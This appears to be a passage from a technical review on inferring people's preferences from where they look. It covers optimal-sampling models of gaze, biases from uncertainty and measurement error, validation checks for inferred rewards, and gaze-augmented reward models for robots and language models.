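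An optimal decision maker works out how much each possible sample would improve her choice if she kept sampling optimally afterwards, then subtracts the expected sampling costs. She takes the sample with the highest net benefit, or stops if none is above zero. Nobody has an exact solution for three items, so Callaway and colleagues approximated the improvement with a weighted average of the gains from three things: taking one more sample, learning the sampled item's exact value, and learning every item's exact value. They tried 8,000 settings of the weights and kept the 80 that earned the most in simulations.

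People don't follow such a policy perfectly, so the last step adds noise with a softmax:

P(sample item i) ∝ exp(λ × net worth of sampling i)

Stopping has a net worth of zero, and λ sets how reliably she takes the best action. The model has the same form as the value-only model, but it depends on how useful it is to look at an item rather than on the value of having it.

### What one more look is worth

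The gain from one more look has an exact formula. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020), a guide to choosing which experiment to run next, calls it the knowledge gradient. Before she looks at item i, a person doesn't know which way her estimate will move, but she can expect its movement to have a standard deviation s_i, where

s_i² = U_i⁴ / (U_i² + σ²)

and σ is the noise in one look. Let g_i be the size of the gap between item i's estimate and the highest estimate among the other items. The look changes her choice only if it moves the estimate across that gap. Averaging over all the possible movements gives

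worth of a look at i = s_i φ(g_i/s_i) − g_i Φ(−g_i/s_i)

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A look is worth more when the item is more uncertain and when the gap is smaller. The direction of the gap doesn't matter. A look at the favourite may show that it is worse than the runner-up, a look at the runner-up may show that it is better than the favourite, and the two discoveries are equally useful.

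In the example of the three coffees, a 400-millisecond look gives the shopper four samples, each with a noise of 2. Together they are as informative as one measurement with a noise of 1. She knows A and C so well that looking at either is worth almost nothing. For B, s is 0.71 and the gap is 0.5, so a look is worth 0.10. An optimal sampler would therefore look at B until she had learned enough, and then choose.

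If B's value were 2.5, it would be 0.5 above A instead of 0.5 below, and a look at B would still be worth 0.10. So if the shopper samples optimally, an observer who starts out thinking 1.5 and 2.5 equally likely should still think so no matter how long the shopper looks at B. Under the value-only model, ten looks were enough to favour 2.5.

### Two options

The formula doesn't account for later looks, but the same conclusion holds when a person plans ahead. The higher of two estimates equals their average plus half the gap between them. She can't expect looking to change the average, because good and bad surprises cancel out, so she gains only by widening the gap. Her beliefs are symmetric, so this gain is the same whichever item has the higher estimate.

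In *Optimal policy for attention-modulated decisions explains human fixation behavior*, Jang, Sharma and Drugowitsch (2021) computed the exact optimum for two items on a fine grid. The two estimates affected the best action only through their difference, and the policies for looking at the left and right items were mirror images.

*Dynamically Aggregating Diverse Information* (Liang, Mu and Syrgkanis, 2019) proves a stronger result for a person who can switch between two options without penalty. The best way to divide her attention doesn't depend on what she learns, and always taking the most useful next look is optimal. If her beliefs about the two options are independent, she studies the more uncertain one until she is equally sure of both, and then divides her attention equally. With A and B on the shelf, the shopper would take 96 samples of B, nearly ten seconds of looking, before she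 turned to A. She might well choose before then, but liking B less would not make her look at A any sooner.

How she divides her looks between two options therefore shows which one she is less sure of. Close decisions take longer, so the total time gives some indication of how much the options differ in value to her, and her choice shows which one she values more.

An observer who doesn't see the choice can sometimes work out whether B is worth more or less than its original rival by pairing B with a different option. Suppose the shopper chooses between B and C, and C is worth 1.0. If B is worth 1.5, the gap is 0.5 and a look at B is worth 0.10. If B is worth 2.5, the gap is 1.5 and a look is worth only 0.004. At a cost of 0.015 per look, she would study B in the first case and choose it almost immediately in the second. This works only if the observer already knows C's value, the shopper's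 uncertainty about B and the approximate cost of a look.

The earlier trial plan, which uses pairs of symbols, can test the model. An optimal sampler's first looks would give a β of zero and a positive γ. If the estimate of β is clearly above zero, the person is not simply sampling optimally. If it is near zero, the experimenter can't infer preferences from the looks in those games and should use three symbols.

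### Three options

With a third option, gaze becomes informative about value because a person can ignore an item that is unlikely to be the best. Suppose items P, Q and R have the value estimates below, each with an uncertainty of 1, and each sample has a noise of 2.

| Item | Estimated value | Gap to best rival | Worth of a 100 ms sample | Worth of a 400 ms look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
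| Q | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| R | 0 | 1.0 | 0.002 | 0.025 |

P and Q are equally worth sampling. A single sample of R is worth 2% as much as one of P or Q, and a longer look is worth 13% as much, so an optimal sampler mostly neglects R.

A value-only model fitted to these looks would correctly identify R as the worst item, but it would give both P and Q a score of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, although Q should score 0.8. Gaze therefore shows which items are in contention but not which of them will win, and analysts usually want to know the winner.

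A person may rarely look at an item she values highly. The shopper would hardly look at coffee A, her favourite, because she already knows it well. High uncertainty can also make an item worth looking at despite a low estimate of its value. If the uncertainty of R alone rose to about 1.6, a 400-millisecond look at it would be worth as much as a look at P or Q. An analyst has to know how uncertain a person is about an item before inferring from a lack of looks that she dislikes it.

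The length of a look also matters. Four samples of R are worth about 13 times as much as one, because a single noisy sample will almost never lift R above P. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* warns that the value of one noisy measurement can give very little guidance for this reason. It recommends finding the number of repeated measurements with the largest gain per measurement and comparing options by that gain. An analyst who considers only one sample at a time will exaggerate how much people should neglect weak items.

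### How well the model predicts people's looks

Callaway and colleagues tested the model on two existing datasets of food choices. Participants rated 70 snacks from −10 to 10 and then made 100 choices among those they had rated above zero. They chose between two snacks at a time in one dataset and among three in the other. The researchers fitted one set of parameters to the even-numbered trials of both datasets and used it to predict the odd-numbered trials. The estimates are in units of the standard deviation of the snacks' values.

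| Parameter | Estimate | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Noise per sample | 2.60 | One sample says little about a snack |
| Cost per sample | 0.0037 | About a tenth of a rating point per second |
| Extra cost of switching | 0.0100 | As much as 2.7 samples |
| Expected value, as a share of the true average | 0.58 | People expect the snacks to be worse than they are |
| λ | 364 | An advantage of 0.01 makes an action 38 times as likely |

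People's low initial expectation explains why they tend to choose what they have looked at longer. If they start by underestimating the snacks, looking at one raises their estimate of its value on average.

The model correctly predicted that value would affect gaze differently in the two datasets. With three snacks, people looked longer at the ones they had rated higher, and they quickly became less likely to look at the worst one as the trial went on. With two snacks, the effect of ratings on looking time was smaller, and Callaway and colleagues attribute it to people's tendency to look last at the snack they choose.

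The third look in the three-snack trials is a more specific test. After looking at two snacks, a person can look at the third or return to the first. People returned to the first more often when they had rated it highly, as the model predicts. If uncertainty alone guided their eyes, they would always have gone to the unseen snack. When people left a snack, they also tended to move to whichever of the other two they had looked at less, which supports a role for uncertainty.

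In two-snack trials, the model overestimates how often people look only once before choosing, perhaps because people like to see both options first. It also underestimates how often they choose the snack they looked at last. In three-snack trials, it underestimates the length of the first two looks and overestimates how long people take to make difficult choices.

These results support the idea that both current estimates and uncertainty guide where people look. They are weaker evidence for this exact model, since Callaway and colleagues say that more data are needed to distinguish their rule, which favours the top two items, from a softmax over estimated values. The model also gives every snack the same uncertainty at the start of a trial. To apply it to the shopper, an analyst would have to give each coffee its own starting uncertainty. The change is simple, but the snack data can't show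 whether the modified model would predict how people look at novel products.

### First looks and last looks

The model predicts that the first look will land at random, because a person learns nothing about an item until she looks at it. But Cavanagh and colleagues' monkeys usually looked first at the better of two pictures. *Orbitofrontal cortex computes gaze-dependent comparisons between attributes rather than integrated values* reports a similar preference in two monkeys choosing between options with two attributes each. When one option was better on both attributes, one monkey looked at it first on 76.5% of trials and the other on 68.5%.

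Adding peripheral vision to the model would not explain why the first look tends to go to the better option. Even if a person or a monkey can tell at a glance which option is better, that gives them no reason to inspect it first. The monkeys in the two-attribute task had to look at an option to choose it, so starting with the one they were likely to choose may have saved them an eye movement. But Cavanagh and colleagues' monkeys chose with a joystick, so this can't be the whole explanation. A model of first looks therefore probably needs a term for value itself, in addition to one for the usefulness of looking.

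The last looks raise a different problem, because a person may already have made up her mind. Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026), in *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, reanalysed data from six food-choice studies. If looking at a snack makes people more likely to choose it, people who chose the snack they had rated lower should have spent an especially long time looking at it. But the difference in looking time between the chosen and rejected snacks was not reliably larger for these inconsistent choices than for consistent ones in any of the datasets. The models of Callaway and colleagues and of Jang and colleagues both fail to match this result.

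Zylberberg and colleagues built an alternative model in which gaze has no effect on the decision. In this model, people decide first and then look at the chosen item while preparing to press the key. The model predicts no difference between consistent and inconsistent choices. It also predicts that people will look at the chosen item even more just after pressing the key than just before, and the data showed this pattern.

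However, the alternative model can't explain all of the association between gaze and choice. In trials with two or three looks, people were more likely to choose the first snack if they had looked at it for longer, and the model predicts no such effect. Early in a trial, gaze probably reflects information gathering, while near the end it probably reflects a decision already made.

An analyst who treats the late looks as sampling will conclude that the chosen item still needed checking, and will therefore underestimate its lead. Leaving out the final look or giving it its own likelihood is safer. These results also suggest another reason why gaze reversed when Sepulveda and colleagues asked people to pick the snack they wanted to avoid. People may look at whatever they are about to select. The trial plan largely avoids this problem by using only the first look.

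### Uncertainty aversion as another explanation

Li and Ma explain the link between looking and choosing with a model that subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. Looking at an item shrinks this penalty, so the item becomes more attractive even if the person's estimate of its value stays the same. The model doesn't assume that people underestimate the snacks; Li and Ma set each participant's expectations to the average of that person's own ratings.

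They fitted this model to the two-snack data from 39 people and compared it with the attentional drift-diffusion model, in which evidence accumulates until it reaches a threshold and the item in view counts for more. Li and Ma's model fitted better by 461 points in total on a measure that penalises extra parameters (95% interval 136 to 887). But a version of the drift-diffusion model in which the threshold falls over time fitted better than theirs by 253 points. Removing uncertainty aversion from their model made its fit worse. The data are therefore compatible with uncertainty aversion but do not establish it.

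Li and Ma's model takes the sequence of fixations as given, as they acknowledge, so it supplies a likelihood for choices but not for fixations. An analyst could combine it with an optimal-sampling model, but that would change the value of a fixation. A person who dislikes uncertainty benefits from becoming surer of whatever she ends up choosing, which is more likely to be the item already ahead.

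For example, a shopper might choose between only P and Q from the table and subtract a penalty of 0.5 per unit of uncertainty. If the shopper counts the reduction in the penalty as a gain, a 400-millisecond look at P is worth 0.29 and one at Q is worth 0.26. Without the penalty, the two looks were equally useful. Uncertainty aversion could therefore make people look slightly more at the better of two options, although nobody has shown that people plan their looks this way.

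### Recovering rewards from an optimal-sampling model

There is no formula for the probability of a whole sequence of looks under the model, so Callaway and colleagues had to estimate it by simulation. They reduced each trial to the item chosen, the number of looks, the total looking time and the share of time on each item. For each set of ratings, they simulated 50,000 trials and counted how often each combination of these measures occurred. These summaries discard the order of the looks, which is some of the best evidence about why people made them.

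The researchers also knew the participants' ratings. But an analyst who wants to infer values has to repeat the simulation for every candidate set of values. With ten possible levels of value, three items can have 220 sets of values, so the analyst would have to simulate 11 million trials for each setting of the noise and costs. Jang and colleagues' exact method doesn't help, because the number of states becomes too large with more than two items.

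The formula for the worth of one look gives an approximation that needs less computation. If the analyst knew the person's beliefs before each look, she could put the worth of looking at each item into a softmax and compute the probability of that look directly. She can calculate the person's uncertainty from the starting uncertainty and the looks so far, but the person's estimates also depend on samples she cannot observe. She therefore has to average the likelihood over many simulated histories of those samples.

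The costs are hard to estimate. Jang and colleagues tried 2,000,000 sets of parameters and chose the one that best reproduced the main patterns in the two-snack data. In their model, switching between items costs the same as 28 milliseconds of looking. Callaway and colleagues' estimates, based on the same data plus the three-snack data, imply about 270 milliseconds. The two models make different assumptions, but a tenfold difference suggests that these data don't determine the cost of switching very well.

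An error in the assumed cost of looking changes the inferred rewards. Suppose the shopper stops looking at B when her uncertainty has fallen to 0.5, because another 400-millisecond look would no longer be worth its cost. If a look costs 0.015, the gap between B and its best rival must be about 0.25. The gap is 0.16 if a look costs 0.03 and 0.32 if it costs 0.0075, so the inferred gap doubles when the assumed cost falls to a quarter.

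People's expectations create a further ambiguity. If the value of every item and the value a person expects all rise by the same amount, her fixations stay the same. An analyst can therefore infer from her fixations whether she finds the items better than she expected, but not how good she finds them, unless the analyst has measured her expectations separately.

The assumption that people sample well doesn't fully specify their behaviour. Callaway and colleagues found that many policies earned nearly the same payoff but produced different patterns of looks. They averaged over 80 of them, but a particular shopper might follow only one.

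If people sample less efficiently than the model assumes, weak items will seem better than they are. Suppose a person's 400-millisecond looks at P, Q and R follow the softmax with λ = 10, except that 20% of them land at random. The random looks raise R's share from 9% to 13%. An analyst who knows everything except R's value and the random looking will conclude that R is close enough to the others to be worth checking, and will estimate its value at 0.39 instead of 0. Habits such as scanning from left to right would have a similar effect. In one of the two-snack datasets, 74% of first looks went to the left. As with a mixture model, the remedy is to add a component for looks driven by habit or position.

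If the shopper simply looks at what she likes, an analyst who assumes optimal sampling and has not measured her uncertainty will wrongly interpret a long look at one of two coffees as a sign that she is unsure of it. This is the opposite of the error made with the value-only model, where looks driven by curiosity are taken as signs of liking. Measuring uncertainty separately would expose the analyst's mistake, because an optimal sampler has no reason to look longer at one of two equally uncertain coffees until she has made her choice.

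## Checking the inferred rewards before relying on them

An analyst who picks the wrong explanation for a long look can infer a reward that is precise and fits the data well but is wrong. An analyst using the value-only model can mistake curiosity for liking, and one using the optimal-sampling model can mistake liking for doubt. Neither mistake necessarily produces a poor fit, so the analyst needs other ways to catch them. The five checks below are worth running in order, because the first needs no fixations and failing it makes the others pointless.

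### Recovering known rewards from simulated looks

The analyst starts with the real trial list, including its menus, measured uncertainties and number of looks per trial, then chooses a value for each item, along with β and γ, and simulates looks from the likelihood. The analyst then fits the model to the simulated looks, compares the estimates with the chosen numbers, and repeats this for a few hundred sets of numbers. *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (Wilson and Collins, 2019) is a general beginner's guide to relating models to data, with example code.

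The simulations should include the cases the analyst is worried about, such as a γ of zero, a negative γ, and values that rise or fall with uncertainty. If the simulated values are unrelated to uncertainty, a hierarchical model that assumes no relationship will pass the test but may fail on real products. Some simulated people should also look out of habit, because leaving out habits inflated the estimated effect of uncertainty in the French choice experiment.

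The correlation between true and recovered values, which researchers often use to summarise recovery, can hide the error that matters most here. Suppose many simulated shoppers differ in how much they like coffee B but share the uncertainties and weights of the earlier example. The value-only model then overestimates B's value by 1.2 for every shopper, yet the correlation between B's true and recovered values is perfect. So the analyst should also compute the average error, separately for familiar and unfamiliar items, and count how often the 95% intervals contain the true value. In 200 simulations they should contain it about 190 times, and fewer than about 184 is a sign of failure.

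Another useful plot shows the error in B's value against the error in γ. If the data can't separate liking from curiosity, the points fall along a line. With β = 1, overestimating γ by one unit lowers B's inferred value by 0.8 relative to A's, because their uncertainties differ by 0.8. Some slope is normal, but a long, thin line means that the prior is determining the estimates.

The weights on value and uncertainty can be recovered well, at least from choices. Aberg and colleagues simulated 200 participants in their learning task, and the recovered weights correlated with the true ones at 0.96 for value and 0.97 for uncertainty. Each recovered weight was almost unrelated to the other true weight.

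In *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025) gave participants three bandit tasks in two sessions six weeks apart, with 236 people in the first session and 175 in both. The researchers fitted a model to each task, simulated choices from the fitted parameters and fitted the model again. All the parameters recovered reasonably well, though those of the Horizon Task did worst. But the model of the two-armed bandit, which had the same three terms as that of Tomov and colleagues, showed a more troubling pattern. The weight on value traded off against the weight on value divided by total uncertainty (a correlation of −0.79). In the first session's real data, the average weight on value was −0.01, as if participants hardly cared which option paid more, because the other term had captured its effect. When the researchers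 dropped that term, the weight on value rose to 0.13.

Even parameters that recover well may not describe a stable trait. Witte and colleagues measured stability with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 if people keep the same relative positions between sessions. For the weight on uncertainty, it was about 0.51 in two of the tasks and 0.30 in the Horizon Task. A much simpler measure, how often a person switched options, was more stable, with values between 0.56 and 0.69. The uncertainty weights also correlated weakly between tasks, at 0.39, 0.17 and 0.12.

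These figures come from choices, and γ for gaze could be more or less stable. If its stability were also 0.5, and a shopper's γ was estimated at 1 above the group average, we would expect it to be only 0.5 above average six weeks later. Reusing the first estimate would then underestimate B by 0.4. An analyst who plans to reuse a person's γ should therefore measure it twice.

The same simulations can show whether rival models can be told apart from the data. The analyst simulates looks from each model, fits every model to every simulated dataset, and counts how often each one wins. *The value of confidence* did this for models of learning, with 250 datasets for each model and combination of parameters, and drew the trials in each dataset as in the real experiment. It reports how often model Y wins when model X produced the data, and how often X produced the data when Y wins. An analyst of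 real looks needs the second figure. Suppose the additive model wins on 90% of additive datasets but also on 40% of mixture datasets. If both models were equally likely beforehand, the additive model is only 69% likely to be the right one when it wins (0.9 / 1.3).

How much the wrong model distorts the inferred rewards matters more. Suppose the shopper follows the mixture model from the earlier example (π = 0.6, β = 1, γ = 3), and the analyst uses the known values of A, B and C to calibrate an additive model. The calibrated model, with β = 0.85 and γ = 1.09, fits that menu perfectly. The analyst then shows the shopper A, C and a new coffee D, which has an uncertainty of 1 and a value of 0. The shopper often looks at D out of curiosity, however little she expects to like it, so the additive model estimates its value at about 0.9. An error that large is a reason to collect the more varied menus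 that distinguish the two models before inferring anything about new products.

### Rewards that fall as items become familiar

If the model has separated value from uncertainty, the inferred rewards of new items should stay level on average as people get to know them. The analyst can check this by holding γ at its estimate and fitting an item's value separately at each level of experience, as in the earlier diagnostic for the value-only model. The table shows the result for coffee B when the true γ is 1.5 and the shopper's estimate of the coffee's value stays at 1.5 throughout.

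| Samples of B | U | Inferred value if γ is set to 1.0 | Set to 1.5 | Set to 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.90 | 1.50 | 1.10 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 1.75 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 1.65 | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| 32 | 0.33 | 1.57 | 1.50 | 1.43 |
| 96 | 0.20 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

A falling reward is a sign that some inflation remains, and a rising one suggests that the analyst has corrected too much.

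The γ in this check has to come from other data. Estimating it from the same looks while assuming constant values selects the γ that keeps the rewards as level as possible, so a level line proves little. One solution is to estimate γ from half of the new items and plot the rewards of the other half.

The check also needs many items, because the person's estimate for a typical item moves by about 0.87 as its uncertainty halves from 1 to 0.5. If γ is set to 1.0, which is a third too small, the average fall over that range is only 0.25, and the analyst would need about 95 new items for an 80% chance of detecting it. If the model leaves out uncertainty, the average fall is 0.75 and about a dozen items are enough.

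Inferred rewards that stay level can still be inflated by an attraction to new things that doesn't fade, as with the monkeys that kept looking at novel pictures without preferring to choose them. If the inferred rewards fall, ratings collected at the start and the end can show whether tastes really changed. If the ratings fall by as much as the inferred rewards do, inflation is probably not the cause.

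### Error in the measured uncertainty

Adding an uncertainty term removes all of the bias only if the analyst measures uncertainty without error. Suppose the analyst wants to estimate the weight of a known predictor of value, such as a rating or a single-origin label, in a model of fixations. The predictor and the true uncertainty are standardised and have correlation ρ. The measured uncertainty is the true uncertainty plus independent noise with variance τ², so its reliability, the share of its variance that comes from true uncertainty, is 1/(1 + τ²).

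If the model leaves out uncertainty, the weight on value is wrong by ργ. If it includes the noisy measure, the share of this bias that remains is

τ² / (1 − ρ² + τ²)

This follows from how a regression divides an effect between correlated predictors. With value held fixed, the true uncertainty has a variance of 1 − ρ², while the noisy measure has a variance of 1 − ρ² + τ². The estimated coefficient on uncertainty is therefore (1 − ρ²)/(1 − ρ² + τ²) of its true size, and the coefficient on value absorbs the missing part in proportion to ρ. The formula is exact for a linear regression on the log-odds of looking and approximate for a softmax.

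| Reliability of measured U | Bias left at ρ = 0.3 | At ρ = 0.6 | At ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11% | 15% | 37% |
| 0.8 | 22% | 28% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 52% | 61% | 84% |
| 0.3 | 72% | 78% | 92% |

With β = 1, γ = 1.5 and ρ = 0.6, leaving out uncertainty gives a value weight of 1.9. Adding a measure of uncertainty with a reliability of one half lowers it only to 1.55. If τ² is very large, the measure is little more than a random number, and *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* points out that nobody would expect controlling for random numbers to remove bias. The direction of the bias depends on the signs of ρ and γ. With ρ = −0.6 and the same measure, the value weight would be too low, at 0.45. *The impact of imprecisely measured covariates on estimating gene-environment interactions* finds the same dependence on sign in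 simulated health data, even when the exposure of interest is measured without error.

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) illustrates the problem with ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which both rise on hot days. In simulations of 120 days, an analysis that controlled only for people's ratings of the heat, which had a reliability of 0.40, still found a false link between ice cream and deaths 92% of the time. Controlling for the recorded temperature removed the link.

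More data makes false findings of this kind more common, because a larger sample makes the leftover bias easier to detect. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's cases, with a sample of 30,000, the false positive rate should have been 5% but was 25% at a reliability of 0.8 and 76% at a reliability of 0.4. A product feature can therefore get a highly significant weight in a gaze model even when it has nothing to do with what people like.

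Researchers can look for this error by measuring uncertainty twice and fitting the model first with one measure, then with the average of the two. If each measure has a reliability of 0.5 and their errors are independent, the average has a reliability of 0.67, and the value weight in the example falls from 1.55 to 1.39. A clear shift like this is a sign of failure, because it means a perfect measure would move the weight further.

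The analyst can also correct the bias directly if she knows the reliability of her uncertainty measure. The ρ in the formula is value's correlation with true uncertainty, which is 0.6 here, not its correlation with the noisy measure, which is only 0.42. The correction is sensitive to the assumed reliability. In the example, the corrected value weight is 0.59 if she assumes a reliability of 0.4, 1.0 if she uses the true reliability of 0.5, and 1.21 if she assumes 0.6. It is better to report all three weights than only the middle one.

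### Choices as an anchor

A choice made in the same trial as the fixations isn't an independent check on the rewards inferred from them, because looking at an option may itself make a person more likely to choose it.

The attentional drift-diffusion model describes how this could happen. A running total x starts at zero, and the person chooses the left item if x reaches +1 and the right item if it reaches −1. As Zylberberg and colleagues set it out, x changes at each step by

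d(r_L − θr_R) + noise, while she looks left

d(θr_L − r_R) + noise, while she looks right

where r_L and r_R are her ratings of the two items, d sets the speed, and θ is between 0 and 1 and discounts the item she isn't looking at. A well-known fit to food choices has θ = 0.3 and d = 0.0002 per millisecond.

Suppose she rates the left snack 4 and the right one 5. On average, x rises by 0.5 per second while she looks left and falls by 0.76 per second while she looks right. If she looks left more than about 60% of the time, x will tend to favour the left snack, even though she rated it lower. In this model, curiosity about a new coffee could make her look at it longer and therefore buy it. An analyst who saw that her looks and her choice agreed would be wrong to treat one as confirmation of the other.

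The model probably overstates how much looking affects choice. Subtracting the second expression from the first gives d(1 − θ)(r_L + r_R), so under the model, where she looks should matter more when she likes both items. Zylberberg and colleagues tested this in four sets of food choices and found that the link between the last look and the choice was no stronger for well-liked pairs, and sometimes weaker. They also cite a meta-analysis of experiments that manipulated attention, which typically shifted choices by only about 2–4% from a 50% baseline.

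The correlation between looking and choosing is much larger than that. In *Uncovering the computational mechanisms underlying many-alternative choice*, each extra percentage point of looking was associated with a rise of 0.46 percentage points in the chance of choosing an item, and each extra rating point with a rise of 3.6 percentage points. About eight extra percentage points of looking therefore predicted the same rise as one extra rating point.

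The link between gaze and choice can appear even when the screen is blank. Ferro, Cash-Padgett and colleagues (2024), in *Gaze-centered gating, reactivation, and reevaluation of economic value in orbitofrontal cortex*, showed two monkeys one gamble and then another, with a blank screen after each. The monkeys often looked at where the gambles had been, and the longer they looked at one of these places, the more likely they were to choose its gamble. This held after the researchers controlled for the size, risk and expected value of the rewards. The evidence is correlational, so the monkeys may have been looking towards a gamble they already favoured.

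A fairer test would use choices made on another occasion, with each item shown for the same fixed time. Nothing the person learns from these choices should be useful later, so that she has no reason to explore.

Such choices still reflect her attitude to uncertainty. Aberg and colleagues studied choices without feedback and found that people's avoidance of rarely sampled objects affected their choices mainly when at least one of the objects was poor. It had no clear effect on choices between two good objects. Witte and colleagues concluded that their participants avoided uncertainty in the Horizon Task when they had one choice left and still avoided it, though less, when they had six. In another of their tasks, participants avoided uncertain options even though seeking them out would have earned more.

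The check regresses the log-odds of each choice on the differences in inferred reward and uncertainty between the items. If the inferred rewards are right and the person is indifferent to uncertainty, the coefficient on uncertainty should be about zero. A clearly negative coefficient suggests that the inference has failed, because the person keeps rejecting uncertain items that their gaze seemed to favour. For example, if the coefficient is 1 on reward and −0.9 on uncertainty, and the person's dislike of uncertainty accounts for between 0 and 0.5 per unit, then the inferred rewards are still inflated by between 0.4 and 0.9 per unit of uncertainty. Choices between two familiar items avoid this ambiguity, but they can only test the rewards of familiar items.

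Testing the inferred rewards of new items means letting the person get to know them before asking her to choose. By then, her curiosity and her dislike of uncertainty should have mostly faded. Any one coffee may have disappointed or delighted her in the meantime, so the test has to average over many coffees.

Whether to fit choices together with looks depends on what the analyst needs. If the aim is to test a gaze model, the choices should stay out of the fit. If the model has already passed and there are few looks per person, adding choices will make the rewards more precise. The joint likelihood for a trial is then

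P(looks, choice) = P(looks | V, U) × P(choice | looks, V, U)

The second factor needs its own weight on uncertainty and a term for looking time. For example, the choice model in *A reinforcement learning and sequential sampling model constrained by gaze data* uses each symbol's share of looking time before the choice. Without the looking-time term, the analyst counts some evidence twice. If the shopper happens to look left first and this nudges her towards the left coffee, her looks and her choice both raise that coffee's estimated value.

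With a joint fit, the analyst can still hold out some choices as a test, but has to hold out every choice that involves certain items. Holding out a random tenth of the trials would make the test too easy, because the items' inferred values would already have been fitted to other choices between the same items.

### Varying the prior on the uncertainty weight

The last check is to refit the model with several defensible priors on γ and see how much the inferred rewards change. With β = 1, the lead of B over A inferred from looks at the three coffees is 0.7 − 0.8γ, and the true lead is −0.5. The table shows the estimated lead and its 95% interval under three normal priors, assuming there are enough looks to estimate each coffee's share of them precisely. The last column adds an estimate of γ, 1.5 ± 0.5, from an experiment on the same shopper.

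| Prior on γ (mean, standard deviation) | B's lead over A, shelf looks only | With the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.5 | 0.7 (−0.1 to 1.5) | −0.3 (−0.6 to 0.1) |
| 0, 2 | 0.7 (−2.4 to 3.8) | −0.5 (−0.9 to −0.1) |
| 1.5, 0.5 | −0.5 (−1.3 to 0.3) | −0.5 (−0.9 to −0.1) |

With the shelf looks alone, the coffee she seems to like more depends on the prior, so the analyst should not report a ranking. When the experiment is included, A comes out as the favourite under all three priors, though under the first the interval just includes zero. The analyst could fairly summarise B's lead as between −0.9 and 0.1, rather than reporting whichever of the three intervals they computed first.

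The priors should differ in more than their width. At least one should allow a negative γ, and at least one should let value and uncertainty be correlated across items. If the inferred reward order of two items changes between reasonable priors, more fixations of the same kind won't determine which order is right, and the analyst needs one of the designs that vary uncertainty or reverse the goal.

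### What published learners assume about uncertainty

None of the learners below measures how unsure a person is about each option. That doesn't mean the rewards they infer are wrong, and the published results don't show how large any resulting bias might be. Some of the checks are easy to apply to these learners.

The prior that Saran and colleagues used in 2019 compares looking times for every pair of objects. A candidate reward loses points if it gives less weight to the object the teacher looked at longer, and it loses more when the ratio of the looking times is larger. If the teacher looked at a plate for six seconds and a bowl for two, a reward that favours the bowl loses 3 points. The score is never above zero, so it makes sense only as the logarithm of a probability. On that reading, a reward that favours the bowl starts out about 5% as probable as one that favours the plate.

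The learner attributes long looks only to reward, so six seconds spent working out what an unfamiliar object was would count as heavily as six seconds spent looking at a valued one. Teachers in the experiment had little reason for such looks. The two instructions, to place a ladle to the left of the plate or to the right of the bowl, led to the same spot, so only gaze could show which one a teacher had followed. The instruction also gave the researchers a known reward to test against, which is rare in this field. Adding gaze reduced the loss from acting on the inferred reward by 67% with five video demonstrations and by 54% with five demonstrations in which the teacher moved the robot's arm by hand. Repeating the experiment with an unfamiliar object in place of the bowl or the plate could test whether the method can tell curiosity from intention.

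Papadopoulos and colleagues predicted which of two AI-generated pictures a person would choose. Without the location of the last fixation, their classifier was right 68% of the time for people outside its training data (95% interval 61% to 74%), where guessing would give 50%. The classifier learns the weight of each gaze measure from people's choices, so it doesn't depend on longer looks meaning greater liking.

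Total looking time still includes the final second of the trial, even when the last fixation's location is left out. Over that second, the chosen picture's share of looking rose from about 50% to 80%. If the rise was steady and people looked only at the pictures, that second alone would add 0.3 seconds to the chosen picture's lead in looking time, which was only 0.17 seconds over the whole trial. Much of the 68% may therefore reflect people looking at a picture they had already decided to choose. Recomputing the measures without the final second would show how much.

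The researchers asked people how confident they were in each choice, but not in their judgment of each picture. Low confidence could mean that both pictures were hard to judge, or that both were easy to judge and equally good. People switched between the pictures more often when they were less confident (0.38 times a second, against 0.31 when highly confident), and the switching rate predicted high confidence with 66% accuracy. Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest using such signals to give uncertain answers less weight when training a reward model. They think training one on gaze alone may be premature.

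*Seeing Eye to AI* (2024) introduced GazeReward, which uses gaze very differently. It trains a reward model to score a language model's responses, using people's stated preferences between pairs of responses. Most collections of such preferences lack recorded eye movements, so a second model predicts from the text how long a reader would spend on each word. The reward model takes these predictions as input alongside the text.

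*Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) builds on this by spreading each word's predicted reading time over its neighbours, because readers also take in text on either side of the word they are looking at. Training sets how far the time spreads in each direction, and in most settings it spread further to the right, as human attention does in English. On one set of preferences, the model's accuracy rose from 68.4% to 74.7% in the most favourable comparison and from 70.3% to 71.9% in the least favourable. The baseline also used predicted reading times, so these gains come from spreading the times out rather than from using gaze.

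In both systems, the stated preferences determine the reward, and the model can learn whether long reading times count for or against a response, so neither system has to assume that readers linger on what they like. But the predicted times depend only on the text, so they can't show that a particular reader was unsure of something other people find easy. The correction for γU therefore can't be applied here, and any attraction to novelty could affect the reward only through the stated preferences. A more useful test would be to replace the predicted reading times with another number computed from the text, such as how rare each word is. If accuracy improved by as much, the benefit would not depend on gaze.
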